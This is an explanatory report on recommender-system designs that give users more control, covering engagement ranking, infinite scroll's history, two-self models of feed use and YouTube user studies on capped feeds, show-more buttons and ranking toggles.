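# Recommender system designs that give users more control: capped feeds, click-to-expand and a choice of ranking objective

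## How engagement-optimised feeds work and what user control could mean

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items, such as videos, posts or songs, for a particular user. Recommenders fill the opening screens of YouTube, Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and X, usually without the user typing a query. The large ones tend to rank items by how likely the user is to click, watch, reply or stay, a practice called engagement optimisation. Researchers and designers who dislike the results have proposed feeds that give users more control. Some stop after a few suggestions, some show more only when the user asks, and some let the user choose what the ranking optimises for. What these redesigns could achieve depends on how feeds work now and on what "control" means, which is harder to define than it sounds.

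### From a pool of posts to a feed

Most recommenders work in similar stages. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022), written by a group that included staff of Meta, Google and Spotify, describes them. Moderation first removes items that break the platform's rules. A fast, rough search then cuts the remaining pool, which may run to billions of items, to a few hundred or a few thousand candidates that might suit the user at that moment. Slower models score each candidate, and the top scorers go into the feed. Many systems finally compare the items with one another, so that the user does not get ten near-identical videos in a row.

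X offers the most detailed public example, because the company has published much of its code. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, traced the 2025 release backwards from the finished "For You" feed to the components that produce it. Each time a user opens the feed, the system gathers about 1,700 candidate posts, some from accounts the user follows and some from strangers. For every candidate a model predicts 15 probabilities, one for each kind of reaction the user might have. In the documentation of a newer version, X (2026) lists the reactions: they include liking, replying, reposting, clicking, lingering on the post and following its author, and also blocking, muting and reporting. The score is a weighted sum:

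score = Σ (weightᵢ × P(actionᵢ))

Welcome reactions carry positive weights. Blocks, mutes and reports carry negative ones, which push a post down.

The weights can determine which post ranks first. According to Bekavac and Mayer, a file that accompanied X's 2023 release gave a reply 27 times the weight of a like. For example, using invented probabilities, a pleasant photograph might have a 20% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply, while a provocative claim has a 5% chance of a like and a 3% chance of a reply. With replies weighted at 27 and likes at 1, the photograph scores 0.20 + 0.27 = 0.47 and the claim scores 0.05 + 0.81 = 0.86, so the claim ranks first. With equal weights, the photograph ranks first, by 0.21 to 0.08. The model's predictions about the user are the same in both cases, but the ranking objective, the quantity that the recommender tries to maximise when it orders items,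 has changed.

X's pipeline also drops posts older than 48 hours before scoring. Under the code's default settings, it multiplies the score of a reply from an unfollowed account by 0.75 twice, which leaves 0.5625 of the original. It then mixes the ranked posts with advertisements and other modules. All 30 weights default to zero in the public code, and X sets the real values elsewhere, so outsiders can list the reactions that X predicts but cannot tell which ones it rewards.

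The predictions are also getting harder to inspect. X's 2026 version produces them with a large neural network adapted from the language model Grok, and the company says it has removed every hand-built feature. In the final step, X still multiplies the predictions by weights. Bekavac and Mayer quote Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, on plans to merge language models with the recommenders behind Facebook, Instagram and Threads.

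### Why platforms rank for engagement

Stray and colleagues define engagement as user behaviour that occurs in the ordinary course of using a platform and that designers take as a sign of value to the user, the platform or another party. The definition allows for the sign to be wrong, since a person can watch a video to the end and wish they had not. Platforms know this, and few rank on engagement alone, though it is still central to most systems. Facebook has asked users whether particular posts were worth their time, YouTube surveys viewers about past recommendations, and some companies train models to predict how a user would answer such questions.

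Platforms optimise for engagement partly because those that sell advertising can show more advertisements when people stay longer. Meta (2025) told investors that better recommendations had led to 5% more time spent on Facebook and 10% more on Threads in the third quarter of that year. Meta (2026) listed its ability to retain or increase engagement, along with its reliance on advertising revenue, among the factors that could make its results differ from its forecasts. The link between time spent and revenue is not entirely direct, though. Stray and colleagues note that many services choose content and advertisements with separate systems that have separate objectives. Subscription services also have a motive to hold attention. *How the Design of YouTube Influences User Sense of Agency* (Lukoff, Lyngs and colleagues, 2021) opens with a remark by Reed Hastings of Netflix, who counted sleep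 among the company's competitors.

The other reason is practical, since clicks and viewing times are recorded automatically, in quantities many orders of magnitude larger than survey answers. Ibrahim, Rocher and Valdivia (2024) point out in *Characterizing and modeling harms from interactions with design patterns in AI interfaces* that each interaction supplies new data, which shapes what the user sees next and so what they can react to. The interface affects this loop by making some reactions easier than others. If an app autoplays a video and the viewer does not stop it, the system may record a viewing that the viewer never chose.

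### How stopping points disappeared

Search results and blogs once came in pages. At the bottom of each page, readers had to decide whether to go on, and if they did nothing, they stopped. Infinite scroll removes that stopping point by loading more items as readers near the bottom.

Infinite scroll began in image search as a convenience. Williams (2012), in *Ideas and Invention (and the story of Bing’s Image Search)*, recounts how he, Nick Craswell and Julie Farago devised it at Microsoft's MSN Search in 2005, after spending a lunch reading logs of user sessions. Users stayed on the first page of results for about 75% of web queries but only 43% of image queries. For image search, it took until page eight for three quarters of queries to end, and one user went past page twenty before clicking on a picture. Because people were paging so much, the team decided to remove the pages, though their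 "infinite" scroll stopped at 1,000 images. According to Search Engine Land, Microsoft launched the feature for both web and image results in March 2006 and dropped it from web results that September.

A second group arrived at the same idea with news in mind. In July 2006, Matt (2006), in *No more “more” pages?*, a post on the blog Signal v. Noise, quoted an argument for an endless page by Atul Varma of the software company Humanized. Varma argued that asking readers to click for the next page breaks their train of thought and "gives them the opportunity to leave the site", and he said that many of them took it. He considered this opportunity a defect, but critics of endless feeds now want to keep it. Some readers saw the problem at once. On the day the post appeared, Cliff Spence commented that the design took away some of the user's control of the page, and he suggested what is now called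 a click-to-expand button, a link at the bottom that would extend the page on request.

Aza Raskin, who worked on the Humanized reader, wrote in the same thread that his group learned of Microsoft's version only after building their own. Raskin is now the person best known for the invention, and has publicly regretted it. In an interview for Masters of Scale's *I regret it*, he recalled the principle that designers fail whenever they ask users to make a choice the users do not care about, and estimated that endless scrolling now wastes half a million human lifetimes a month. Going by the dates, Microsoft's work came first, since Williams puts it in 2005 and the year given in Raskin's interview is 2006.

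Autoplay removes the natural stopping point at the end of a video by starting the next recommendation, much as infinite scroll removed the one at the end of a page. Watching then continues unless the user acts to stop it. Friction is a small added step or delay before an action. Ibrahim and colleagues, reviewing research on harmful interface designs, treat its absence as a distinct pattern because effortless use can also be impulsive.

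### Autonomy and the feeling of control

Most discussions of user control conflate autonomy with sense of agency. Autonomy means acting on goals and values that one endorses on reflection, while sense of agency is the experience of initiating one's own actions. Lukoff and colleagues divide sense of agency into the feeling of control in the moment and the judgement a person makes afterwards. They study the judgement by asking people what makes them feel more or less in control of their time on YouTube.

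Users can feel more or less in control of a feed than they are. Suppose a user moves a slider marked "less outrage" and then picks every video by hand. She feels in control, but the slider does nothing, and the list she picks from is still ordered to keep her watching as long as possible. Stray and colleagues cite research on such placebo controls, which can raise satisfaction without improving anything, and other research in which users failed to notice large effects of controls that did work. Now suppose a man comes home tired and spends an hour on whatever the app plays, as he decided to that morning. He chooses nothing during that hour and would report little control over it, but the evening went as he intended and he is glad of it the next day. Such cases are common enough to matter for design. Lukoff and colleagues found that people who came to YouTube to unwind, with nothing particular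 in mind, wanted the app to lead.

Psychology and philosophy give different accounts of why autonomy matters. Self-determination theory, a theory of motivation, counts autonomy as one of three basic human needs. Lukoff and colleagues draw on it to argue that feeling in control of one's actions is integral to autonomy, and therefore matters in itself, apart from any effect on sleep or work. In a later doctoral thesis, *Designing to Support Sense of Agency for Time Spent on Digital Interfaces*, Lukoff (2022) goes further and calls sense of agency itself a basic psychological need. The woman whose slider does nothing is a reason to hesitate here, because she feels in control, yet it is hard to believe that her need for autonomy has been met.

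The reflective-endorsement account, which comes from philosophy, holds that a person acts autonomously when they would endorse their motive after thinking it over. It relies on the fact that people have views about their own desires. Someone can want another video and also wish they didn't. The man on the sofa is autonomous on this account, but someone who scrolls until two in the morning against their own resolution is not, even if every swipe was deliberate.

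A rating of felt control measures a user's sense of agency but does not show whether they have autonomy. Some researchers therefore also ask about goal alignment, meaning how far a session supported the user's longer-term goals. This comes closer to measuring reflective endorsement, although it still relies on self-report.

More control can work against a person's considered goals. Stray and colleagues describe a user who asks for dieting videos when the platform could infer that they have an eating disorder. They ask whether the platform may, or perhaps must, refuse, and they leave the question open. Following the user's instruction here may not give them what they would endorse on reflection, but it is a strong claim for a company to say it knows what that is better than the user does.

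### Timers outside the app and changes inside it

The most common tools for managing app use leave the feed unchanged. Android and iOS both include tools that count the minutes a person spends in each app and can limit them. Lukoff and colleagues call these external mechanisms, which monitor or restrict an app without changing how it works inside. A lockout timer, for example, works the same way on a video app as on a game. Internal mechanisms are features of the app itself that shape how people use it, such as autoplay or the number of suggestions on the home screen. Lukoff and colleagues place the two types at the ends of a spectrum because some features fall between them. YouTube's "take a break" reminder, for instance, is inside the app but behaves much like a timer.

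Time is easy to count and understand, and people can set a limit without waiting for the platform to change anything. But minutes are often a poor measure of what people want. A user may want less of Facebook's news feed but the same amount of its groups, or less scrolling at dinner but not on the bus. In Lukoff's research on the YouTube app, most of the goals users named concerned the quality of what they watched, and only a minority concerned the quantity. A lockout also blocks the useful parts of an app along with the rest, and many users are reluctant to give those up.

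Lukoff and colleagues add that external tools can only react to an app's temptations, which its designers remain free to strengthen. Changing the app itself avoids this problem, but if the platform's owner won't make the change, an outsider must rebuild the interface.

### What a redesign can change

Redesigning the recommender itself can change how many suggestions appear, what the user must do to get more, and what the ranking optimises for. A capped feed shows a fixed number of suggestions and then stops. Click-to-expand shows more suggestions only when the user asks. An objective toggle lets the user choose what the ranking favours, such as popular videos or videos that fit a stated interest.

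| Design | How many suggestions appear | What the user does to get more | What the ranking aims at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endless feed | No limit | Keeps scrolling | Mainly engagement |
| Autoplay | One after another, no limit | Nothing | Mainly engagement |
| Capped feed | A fixed number | Searches, or goes without | Unchanged |
| Click-to-expand | A fixed number at a time | Presses a button | Unchanged |
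| Objective toggle | Unchanged | Unchanged | What the user selects |

A cap alone limits how many items a feed shows but doesn't change how the platform chooses them. If a platform ranks videos by expected watch time and shows only the top three, the user still gets the three they are expected to watch longest.

Click-to-expand combines a cap with a small friction. One of the YouTube mockups by Lukoff and colleagues, for example, shows three recommendations above a button for more. If people watch less after such a change, the cause may be the shorter list, the click, or both, and separating the effects requires a comparison that varies each independently. The click is also a weak barrier for someone who wants to continue. In the logs that Williams and his colleagues read, a quarter of image searches went past page eight, with a click at every page. Most web searches ended on page one, presumably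 because people had found what they were looking for. The effect of a small friction probably depends on how strongly the person wants the next item, which models of people with conflicting preferences distinguish from how much the person benefits.

An objective toggle changes the weights in the scoring formula or adds a new term to it. The technical obstacle looks small on X, because its code reads the weights while running and can already give different values to different experimental groups. It is harder to make each option do what users expect from its name. Bekavac and Mayer warn that the names of X's content labels are weak evidence of the criteria behind them, and the same is true of a button marked "educational". The system could select educational videos but still order them by expected watch time. A toggle also doesn't shorten the feed unless the designer adds a cap.

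## What theory predicts about caps, friction and choice of objective

The theoretical case for redesigning feeds starts from the fact that people often stay on a feed when they would rather have left. Engagement optimisation assumes that people prefer what they freely choose, an inference economists call revealed preference. On that assumption, a feed needs no cap or expand button, since anyone who has had enough will leave.

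### Why behaviour can mislead

Ekstrand and Willemsen (2016) argued in *Behaviorism is Not Enough* that recommender designers had come to rely so heavily on users' behaviour that they ignored what users said whenever the two disagreed. They cited a talk by Neil Hunt about Netflix, which judged its recommender mainly by whether people watched films. That measure could not distinguish subscribers who benefited from the service from those who were addicted to it.

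Past behaviour predicts future behaviour very well. But suppose a man says he wants documentaries and watches sitcoms every night. His viewing log can't show which of two explanations is right. According to Ekstrand and Willemsen, he may not understand his own tastes, in which case the recommender should ignore what he says and offer sitcoms. Or he may be unhappy with his habit, in which case more sitcoms will entrench it.

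The log of clicks and views may also be skewed. According to *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026), fast emotional reactions account for a disproportionate share of it, so algorithms trained on it learn more about what people react to than about what they would choose on reflection.

Present bias is one well-studied reason people act against their own plans. O'Donoghue and Rabin (1997), in *Doing It Now or Later*, describe it as a tendency to give more relative weight to the earlier of two future moments as it gets closer. Economists often model it by multiplying the value of everything in the future by a number β between 0 and 1. Suppose watching a video at midnight gives a viewer 3 points of pleasure immediately and 4 points of tiredness the next day, and her β is 0.5. That morning, both are still in the future, so the video is worth 0.5 × 3 − 0.5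 × 4 = −0.5 and she plans to go to bed instead. At midnight the pleasure is immediate, so the video is worth 3 − 0.5 × 4 = 1 and she watches it.

Duke University's *Naive QH Discounting* (2024), a set of lecture slides, separates people with this bias into the sophisticated, who know they have it, and the naive, who don't. O'Donoghue and Rabin modelled people who must do something exactly once and found that, when the reward is immediate, sophisticated people give in sooner than naive ones. Someone who expects to give in tomorrow has little reason to hold out today. People scroll repeatedly, so the result applies to feeds loosely at best, but it does count against the idea that telling users about their weakness is enough.

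### A feed with two selves

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, built this kind of inner conflict into a mathematical model of a feed. They compare the platform to a party host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips and refills it, though the guest may have been hoping that someone would take the bowl away. The platform in the model likewise tries to make users happy and ignores advertising revenue, but it can observe only how long they stay.

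The model divides the user into an impulsive self and a deliberate self, which Kleinberg and colleagues call system 1 and system 2. Items arrive one at a time, and four quantities determine what happens:

- v̄ is the average value of an item to the deliberate self, for as long as its interest lasts.
- W is what the user could have gained elsewhere in the time one item takes.
- q, the "span", is the probability after each item that the deliberate self still wants more.
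- p, the "moreishness", is the probability that an item hooks the impulsive self, which then goes straight on to the next one before the deliberate self can intervene.

A session has two phases. At first the deliberate self is getting something out of the feed. This lasts for 1/(1 − q) items on average, each with a net gain of v̄ − W. Then the deliberate self has had enough, but the user can leave only when an item fails to hook the impulsive self. That takes another p/(1 − p) items on average, and each of them costs W. Adding the phases gives

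expected net benefit = (v̄ − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Moreishness lengthens the session and lowers the benefit. The deliberate self foresees all this and opens the app only if the expected benefit is positive. With v̄ = 3 and W = 1, some invented values of p and q give these results:

| Feed | p | q | Expected items per session | Expected net benefit |
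|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.5 | 0.80 | 6 | 9 |
| More moreish | 0.9 | 0.80 | 14 | 1 |
| Longer span | 0.5 | 0.923 | 14 | 25 |
| More moreish still | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0 (user stays away) | 0 |

In the second and third rows, sessions grow from 6 items to 14. The user loses nearly all the benefit of the feed in one case and gains a great deal in the other, but the platform cannot tell which from session length alone. In the last row, a slight further rise in moreishness makes visiting worse for her than staying away, so she quits. Kleinberg and colleagues think this may be why the people who announce that they are deleting their accounts are often the heaviest users. They prove that if a platform can vary only moreishness, the setting that maximises engagement leaves the user with zero net benefit.

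Usually other things vary with p, because content that hooks people is often more enjoyable too. Suppose that, in the feed above, the value of an item rises steadily from 3 to 4 as p goes from 0 to 1. The user's benefit then grows until p is about 0.55 and declines after that, reaching zero at about 0.94. A platform that started with a low p would be right to optimize for engagement for some time, but it couldn't tell from session lengths when to stop.

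Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that engagement is a nearly safe guide if no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly equal value. If the more engaging content is worse for the user, it must be more moreish than the alternative, or hold the user's interest longer while giving less value per item. For example, a long series of instructional videos may hold a user's interest longer than one short video that would have answered the question. Engagement can therefore be a poor guide even when nobody is acting on impulse.

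These results depend on some of the model's assumptions. The model assumes that items are independent draws from an unchanging pool and that users do not form habits. It also assumes that users can correctly estimate what a visit will be worth to them. Without that assumption, the "cold turkey" result weakens, since naive users who always expect to stop after five videos could keep visiting for years even though the visits leave them worse off. The most disputed assumption is that only the deliberate self's preferences count as the user's own.

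The model also covers the interface. Autoplay raises p because it gives the deliberate self fewer chances to step in. Kleinberg and colleagues treat a suggested break as an item with low moreishness, low value and high span, and show that mixing breaks into a feed averages these three quantities across its items. Suppose a platform replaces one item in five with a break that has no moreishness, no value and the maximum span (p = 0, v̄ = 0, q = 1). In the very moreish feed from the table's second row, the expected session falls from 14 items to about 9, breaks included, and the net benefit rises from 1 to about 6. In a feed with p = 0.1, the same breaks lower the net benefit from 9.9 to 8.7. So a result from one app, or even from one kind of video, may not hold for another.

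### A cap, a button and two viewers

A cap on a video feed can help one user and hurt another who wants something different. For example, user A has come to look something up. A gains 3 points from each of the first three videos and loses 1 point on each later one, but tends to keep watching. User B is relaxing and gains 1 point from every video. Without a cap, both watch twelve videos, so A nets 9 − 9 = 0 points and B nets 12. A cap at three videos gives A 9 points and B 3, so A gains 9 points from the cap and B loses 9.

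A button could replace the cap. It appears after the third video and takes 0.5 points of effort to press. B always presses it. A stops after three videos with probability 0.6 and otherwise presses it and watches all twelve. A's average is 0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × (0 − 0.5) = 5.2.

| Design | A's net gain | B's net gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endless feed | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| Cap at three videos | 9 | 3 | 12 |
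| Button after three videos | 5.2 | 11.5 | 16.7 |

The button gives a higher total than the endless feed because it stops A more often than B, and the size of its advantage depends on the stopping probability. If A stops with probability s, A's average is 9.5s − 0.5. At s = 0.1 that is only 0.45 points, and below about 0.05 A would be better off without the button. The result depends just as much on B. If B also stopped at the button six times in ten, B's average would fall to 6.4 and the total to 11.6, slightly worse than the endless feed. A study that reports only how much a button reduced viewing therefore omits the most important information, whose viewing it reduced.

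Repeating the button after every third video raises A's average to about 6.8 if A stops with probability 0.6 each time, and lowers B's gain to 10.5. Assuming a constant 0.6 probably makes the design look more effective than it is, because someone who has pressed the button once is likely to press it again.

A and B may well be the same person in different sessions. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) defines a user's type by what they intend in a given session. Its example is someone who wants calm music while working and a favourite singer's distracting songs when relaxing. A platform could learn this listener's average preference and still be unable to tell which kind of session they were in. With a button, the user can choose each time instead of having the same cap in every session.

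The number of suggestions shown at once is separate from the length of the feed. Kleinberg and colleagues extend their model to a user who picks the next video from a list. Having to pick interrupts the impulsive self, but each thumbnail is another chance to hook it. If each thumbnail independently has a 10% chance of doing so, three will hook the user 27% of the time and twelve will do so 72% of the time. But a longer list also gives the deliberate self a better top choice. In their calculations, the list that is best for the user tends to be shorter than the one that maximises engagement, although they construct a case in which a longer list makes the user choosier, so that she watches less and benefits more. A cap of three suggestions might be right for a particular app, but no specific number follows from the theory.

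### Changing what the ranking aims at

In the simplest version of an objective toggle, the ranking adds two predictions together:

score = (1 − w) × predicted engagement + w × predicted considered value

Considered value here means how good the user would judge the item to be on reflection, and the toggle sets the weight w between 0 and 1. Take two videos with invented predictions:

| Video | Predicted engagement | Predicted considered value | Score at w = 0.2 | Score at w = 0.8 |
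|---|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrity gossip | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.76 | 0.34 |
| Science lecture | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.56 | 0.74 |

The gossip ranks first at the lower weight, and the lecture ranks first at the higher weight. Their order switches at w = 0.4, so a slider that ran only from 0 to 0.3 would never reverse them, even if it felt responsive to users.

Without a toggle, users can try to steer an engagement-driven ranking by refusing to click, but Shirali's model shows how demanding this is. Suppose a tempting video holds someone for ten minutes on average and a rewarding one for four. The platform does better with the tempting video unless the user turns it down more than 60% of the time, and each time she does, she gives up the enjoyment it would have brought. Refusing is worthwhile only for users who look far enough ahead. The others end up with the feed the platform prefers. Shirali finds that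 a signal that takes a little effort, such as clicking a button that does nothing else for the user, greatly reduces the foresight needed, because it lets her express disinterest without leaving. In this model, friction helps by giving the algorithm information rather than by slowing the user down.

The harder problem with a toggle is obtaining the second prediction. Stray and colleagues point out that deciding not to optimise for engagement leaves open what to optimise for instead. Platforms have to ask users to learn about considered value, and few answers are available. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using those answers to diagnose a feed rather than to rank every item in it. For instance, if satisfaction rises with session length and then falls, the content is probably valuable but also very moreish. A platform could also switch on autoplay and see which videos gain most. If gossip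 gains far more than science, gossip is probably more moreish, and the ranking can rely less on engagement for gossip.

It also matters when the platform asks users what they want. *So, Tell Me What Users Want, What They Really, Really Want!* (Lyngs, Binns and colleagues, 2018) sets out the options in a satirical, fictional argument among executives at a technology company. One proposes checking now and then whether users are doing what they most want to be doing at that moment. A colleague objects that people often regret things they wanted at the time, and would have them review their past activity and rate how well it fits their ideal self. Another replies that regret is unreliable too, since someone who regrets one course of life might have regretted the alternative more. She would rather use the judgement of older users with similar tastes, or of experts, which raises the question of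 who chooses them. A real platform would have to settle the same points before it could train a model to predict considered value. One experiment used an approach close to the ideal-self proposal, training recommendations on what people said they would ideally like.

Ekstrand and Willemsen propose letting users choose among several algorithms, each with an explanation. These choices would provide data on what people want for a given purpose, but not on whether the algorithm delivered it.

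### Commitment devices and microboundaries

A user who sets a cap in the morning to restrain herself at midnight is using a commitment device. Bryan, Karlan and Nelson (2009), in *Commitment Contracts*, define this as an arrangement people make to help them carry out a plan when they themselves are the most likely obstacle to it. Because the definition includes motive, a cap qualifies if a user chooses it from a settings menu for this purpose, but not if a platform imposes it on everyone. Commitments can be hard, with a real penalty, such as a savings account that forfeits interest after a missed deposit, or soft, with only psychological consequences, such as a separate account labelled "Hawaiian Vacation".

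Most controls inside apps are soft, meaning that users can easily reverse them, and the midnight viewer shows why they might fail. The next video is worth 1 point to her at midnight, so if switching off the cap takes 0.2 points of effort, she will switch it off and watch. Only a cap that took more than 1 point of effort to undo would stop her, and in the morning she would have been glad to accept one. Still, there are reasons to think soft controls could work, and researchers have given people a video app with a focus mode they could leave whenever they liked. Bryan and colleagues observe that soft commitments seem to be more common than hard ones, although economists have very little satisfactory theory to explain them.

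Hard commitments can hurt people who misjudge how they will feel or what they will need later. Bryan and colleagues imagine a runner who promises a friend $1,000 if she walks any part of a ten-mile training run. The promise may be a good idea if it keeps her running, but if she has misjudged how she will feel at mile seven, she walks anyway and loses the money. Similarly, someone who locks herself out of an app for the evening may then need one of its videos to fix a leaking tap.

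Cox, Gould and Cecchinato (2016), in *Design Frictions for Mindful Interactions*, describe a gentler device, the microboundary, which is a small obstacle before an action that creates a brief moment for reflection. They call it a smaller version of keeping a credit card in a block of ice. It works by interrupting an automatic action, so even a very small obstacle may stop someone who was scrolling without really deciding to. It will do little for the midnight viewer, who has thought about the next video and wants it. In the worked example, A's stopping probability would be high if A watches out of inattention and low if A watches out of temptation.

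The evidence that Cox and colleagues offer is indirect. In one experiment, people copied numbers more accurately when the font was harder to read, but the task gave them no temptation to resist. Food diaries have helped people lose weight, which Cox and colleagues attribute to the effort of making each entry, though knowing what one has eaten could explain it too. Their review also suggests that the length of a delay matters, since people locked out of a task for too long turn to something else. They leave open whether users get used to microboundaries. If pressing the button became as automatic as scrolling, A's stopping probability could fall towards 5%, where the button no longer helps A.

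### Which self should count

The two-self models assume that the deliberate self is the one to satisfy. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) reject that assumption in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*. They criticise a practice in behavioural economics of treating inconsistent choices as mistakes and trying to work out what the person would have chosen without those mistakes. They argue that this practice assumes a perfectly rational agent is trapped inside each human being, and that psychology gives no reason to believe in one.

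Infante and colleagues discuss an experiment in which workers chose a free snack for delivery a week later. Those who chose in the late afternoon, when most people are hungry, picked unhealthy snacks more often than those who chose after lunch. This pattern seems somewhat irrational, because the time of day when someone chooses is a poor reason to want a different snack a week later, but it does not follow that the healthy snack was the right choice. Infante and colleagues also imagine a cafeteria customer who takes cake or fruit depending on which is nearer the front. They argue that even with unlimited attention, information and self-control, he might have no settled preference between the two. Treating slow, deliberate thinking as the true self does not help either. On their reading of the psychology, it may have evolved to assist automatic thinking and need not be able to decide everything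 alone.

The philosopher Daniel Hausman, whose criticism Infante and colleagues answered in *On the Econ within* (2016), denies that the approach needs an inner agent. If a woman cares about her health, knows that sugar binges damage it and regrets every binge, her attitudes are enough evidence that she would be better off without them. Infante and colleagues allow that a two-self model may be reasonable for drug users who repeatedly try to quit and fail. Some feed users are in a similar position, having deleted and reinstalled an app several times. The case for capping their feeds is much stronger than the case for capping the feed of someone who merely watches a lot.

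One of the fictional executives in the dialogue by Lyngs and colleagues suggests another possible reply, which is to help people reflect on what they want and then let them set their own nudges. This partly removes the designer from the judgement, but one self still has to choose for another. Bryan and colleagues point out that the later self may be better informed. When Rachel set out on her run, she was relying on a memory of pain that had probably faded, but by mile seven she knows how much her legs hurt. Similarly, a person who sets a three-video cap at breakfast does not know what the day will be like.

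The objection also applies to existing feeds. If nobody can say which self is the real one, a platform has no more reason to treat an hour of late-night viewing as the user's true preference than a critic has to dismiss it. Ranking by watch time favours whichever self keeps watching, without giving the user a say. An app must have some default, but the uncertainty seems to be a reason to let users change it and to offer them that choice at more than one time of day.

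## What users say in surveys and design sessions

The models don't cover what users would ask for, a question researchers have studied most thoroughly for YouTube. In a 2021 study, Lukoff and colleagues surveyed 120 people about which parts of the YouTube app made them feel in control. They then drew alternative designs based on the answers and showed them to 13 users in Seattle. The drawings included all three ideas in this report: a short list of suggestions, a button for more and a choice of what the ranking favoured.

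### Which features give people a sense of control

Lukoff and colleagues recruited the survey respondents on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. They accepted only people in the United States whose YouTube app had recorded at least three hours of use in the past week, and the median respondent watched 101 minutes a day. Each had to name three things about the app that made them feel most in control of how they spent their time on it, and three that made them feel least in control.

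The survey produced 720 responses. The researchers discarded those that were empty or unrelated to the app's interface, which left 467 that named a specific feature. In 28 of the discarded responses, people attributed their feeling of control to willpower, while only one attributed a loss of control to a lack of willpower. Lukoff and colleagues suspect that people credit themselves when they feel in control and blame something external when they don't. If so, the survey makes the app look somewhat worse than it is.

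Recommendations accounted for 27% of the 467 responses, more than twice as many as any other feature.

| Feature | Responses | Share saying it reduced control |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations | 128 | 77% |
| Advertisements | 55 | 98% |
| Playlists | 39 | 0% |
| Search | 36 | 33% |
| Subscriptions | 35 | 0% |
| Autoplay | 32 | 87% |
| Viewing history and statistics | 28 | 7% |
| Play controls | 24 | 12% |
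| Notifications | 15 | 53% |

Respondents disliked it when the app acted before they had agreed, such as by autoplaying videos. YouTube playlists also play videos automatically, but no respondent said playlists took away control. The difference seems to be that users pick the videos in advance and the list has an end, which respondents called a "good place to stop". A guitar teacher described saving videos to YouTube's Watch Later list while out and playing them later in the studio. Lukoff and colleagues use the term "microplans" for light plans like these, which usually guide a single session.

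The 77% figure for recommendations combines complaints that would need different remedies. All 42 responses about irrelevant recommendations said they reduced control, for instance by causing unwanted scrolling. Of the 45 responses about relevant recommendations, 53% said they reduced control. Some people liked that the algorithm matched their tastes, while others could not resist what it recommended. The other 41 responses were about settings, and 81% of them were negative. People wanted to change where recommendations appeared, how many there were and what they contained, but either couldn't or didn't know how.

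These percentages work out to about 99 responses in which users blamed recommendations for a loss of control. The reason was irrelevance in 42 of them, poor settings in about 33, and recommendations that were too appealing in only about 24. Critics of engagement optimisation mostly talk about this last problem. A cap would do little for someone who complains of irrelevance, since a shorter list of irrelevant suggestions is no better. Users also cited recommendations about 29 times as something that gave them control, slightly more often than search, so removing recommendations would take away something that some users value.

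Three respondents were glad that they could mark a video "Not interested". One of them used the option on videos that were tempting but not educational. The app has no separate option for videos that users find tempting but want to avoid, so the recommender receives the same signal as when a video bores them.

The survey doesn't measure how common it is to feel out of control on YouTube. Every respondent had to name three features that made them feel in control and three that made them feel out of control, whether or not the app bothered them, and the percentages are shares of responses rather than of people.

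### Three versions of each feature, on paper

To prepare for the design sessions, five members of the team came up with 67 ideas and sketched 33 of them. They scored the sketches on novelty, feasibility and expected effect on sense of agency, with the last counting double, and made mockups of the best seven. Four of these changed features inside YouTube. For each feature, the team drew three versions that it expected to give the user low, medium and high control.

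| Feature | Low control | Medium control | High control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home-screen recommendations | Unlimited | Three, then a "show more" button | None |
| Search results | "Fun" results first | A toggle between "fun" and "relevant" | "Relevant" results first |
| Autoplay | The next video starts by itself | The app shows the next video without playing it | No next video |
| Watch Later | No button | Small button | Large button |

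The choice of ranking objective therefore applied to search results, not the home feed. *SwitchTube* (Lukoff, Lyngs and colleagues, 2023), a later paper by much of the same team, reproduces the drawing, in which a user has searched for how to cook a turkey. The "fun" list has videos such as "Cute Dog Cooks Thanksgiving Dinner", and the "relevant" list has videos such as "Easy Roast Turkey for Beginners". In the medium-control version, the user can switch between the two lists.

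The turkey example makes the choice easy, because someone who has typed a query has already said what they want, and the designers meant the "fun" results to be too engaging. A home screen has no query to judge a video's relevance against, so a similar toggle there would need another standard, such as a stated interest, and people might react to it differently. Lukoff and colleagues accept that even within search, a leisure query such as "Funny cat videos" could have led to different findings.

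The mockups also don't separate reactions to a cap from reactions to a button for more suggestions. Participants could compare an endless list to three suggestions with a way to get more, or to no suggestions at all, but nobody saw three suggestions with no way to get more.

The 13 participants had a median age of 29 and watched a median of 52 minutes of YouTube a day, about half as much as the survey respondents. Before showing them the mockups, the researchers gave them home, search and video screens with no recommendations and asked them to draw whatever would make them feel more in control and then, on a fresh copy, less in control. For less control, people filled the home screen with recommendations that scrolled forever, in one case in every direction. They also removed the details that help people judge a video before opening it. One participant compared the result to Costco, where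 a customer looking for cookies has to walk down every aisle because there are no signs.

The drawings for more control displayed the search bar prominently, and one home screen had nothing else on it. Another participant imagined the app suggesting six topics likely to interest the user, who would choose one before seeing any videos. This is a compromise in which the algorithm still narrows the options but the user has to decide what kind of thing to watch. Someone else wanted to filter how-to videos by how long the task would take, such as the time needed to cook a recipe. None of these designs requires a shorter list, and they would help with the irrelevance that so many survey respondents had complained about.

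Each participant looked at three mockups of a feature in random order, without knowing which one the team considered high-control, and ranked them by how much they would like to use them. They had about a minute to look before asking questions. The paper explains the preferences through quotations but doesn't tally the rankings, so readers can't tell how many of the 13 participants preferred three recommendations to none.

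### Why the reason for a visit matters

Participants often could not settle on one version because their preference depended on why they had opened the app. When they had a specific intention, such as following a recipe or watching last night's basketball highlights, they wanted more control than YouTube gives them. They preferred to let YouTube do more of the choosing when they wanted to unwind or look around.

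One participant, looking at a mockup, said they would choose the home screen without recommendations to learn how to do something, and the one with a button for more to take their mind off things. Even then, they did not ask for the endless version, which suggests that a button need not spoil a relaxed session, though this is only one person's response to a mockup. Another participant objected to the screen without recommendations, saying that having to search would put them in control but take more time for no benefit.

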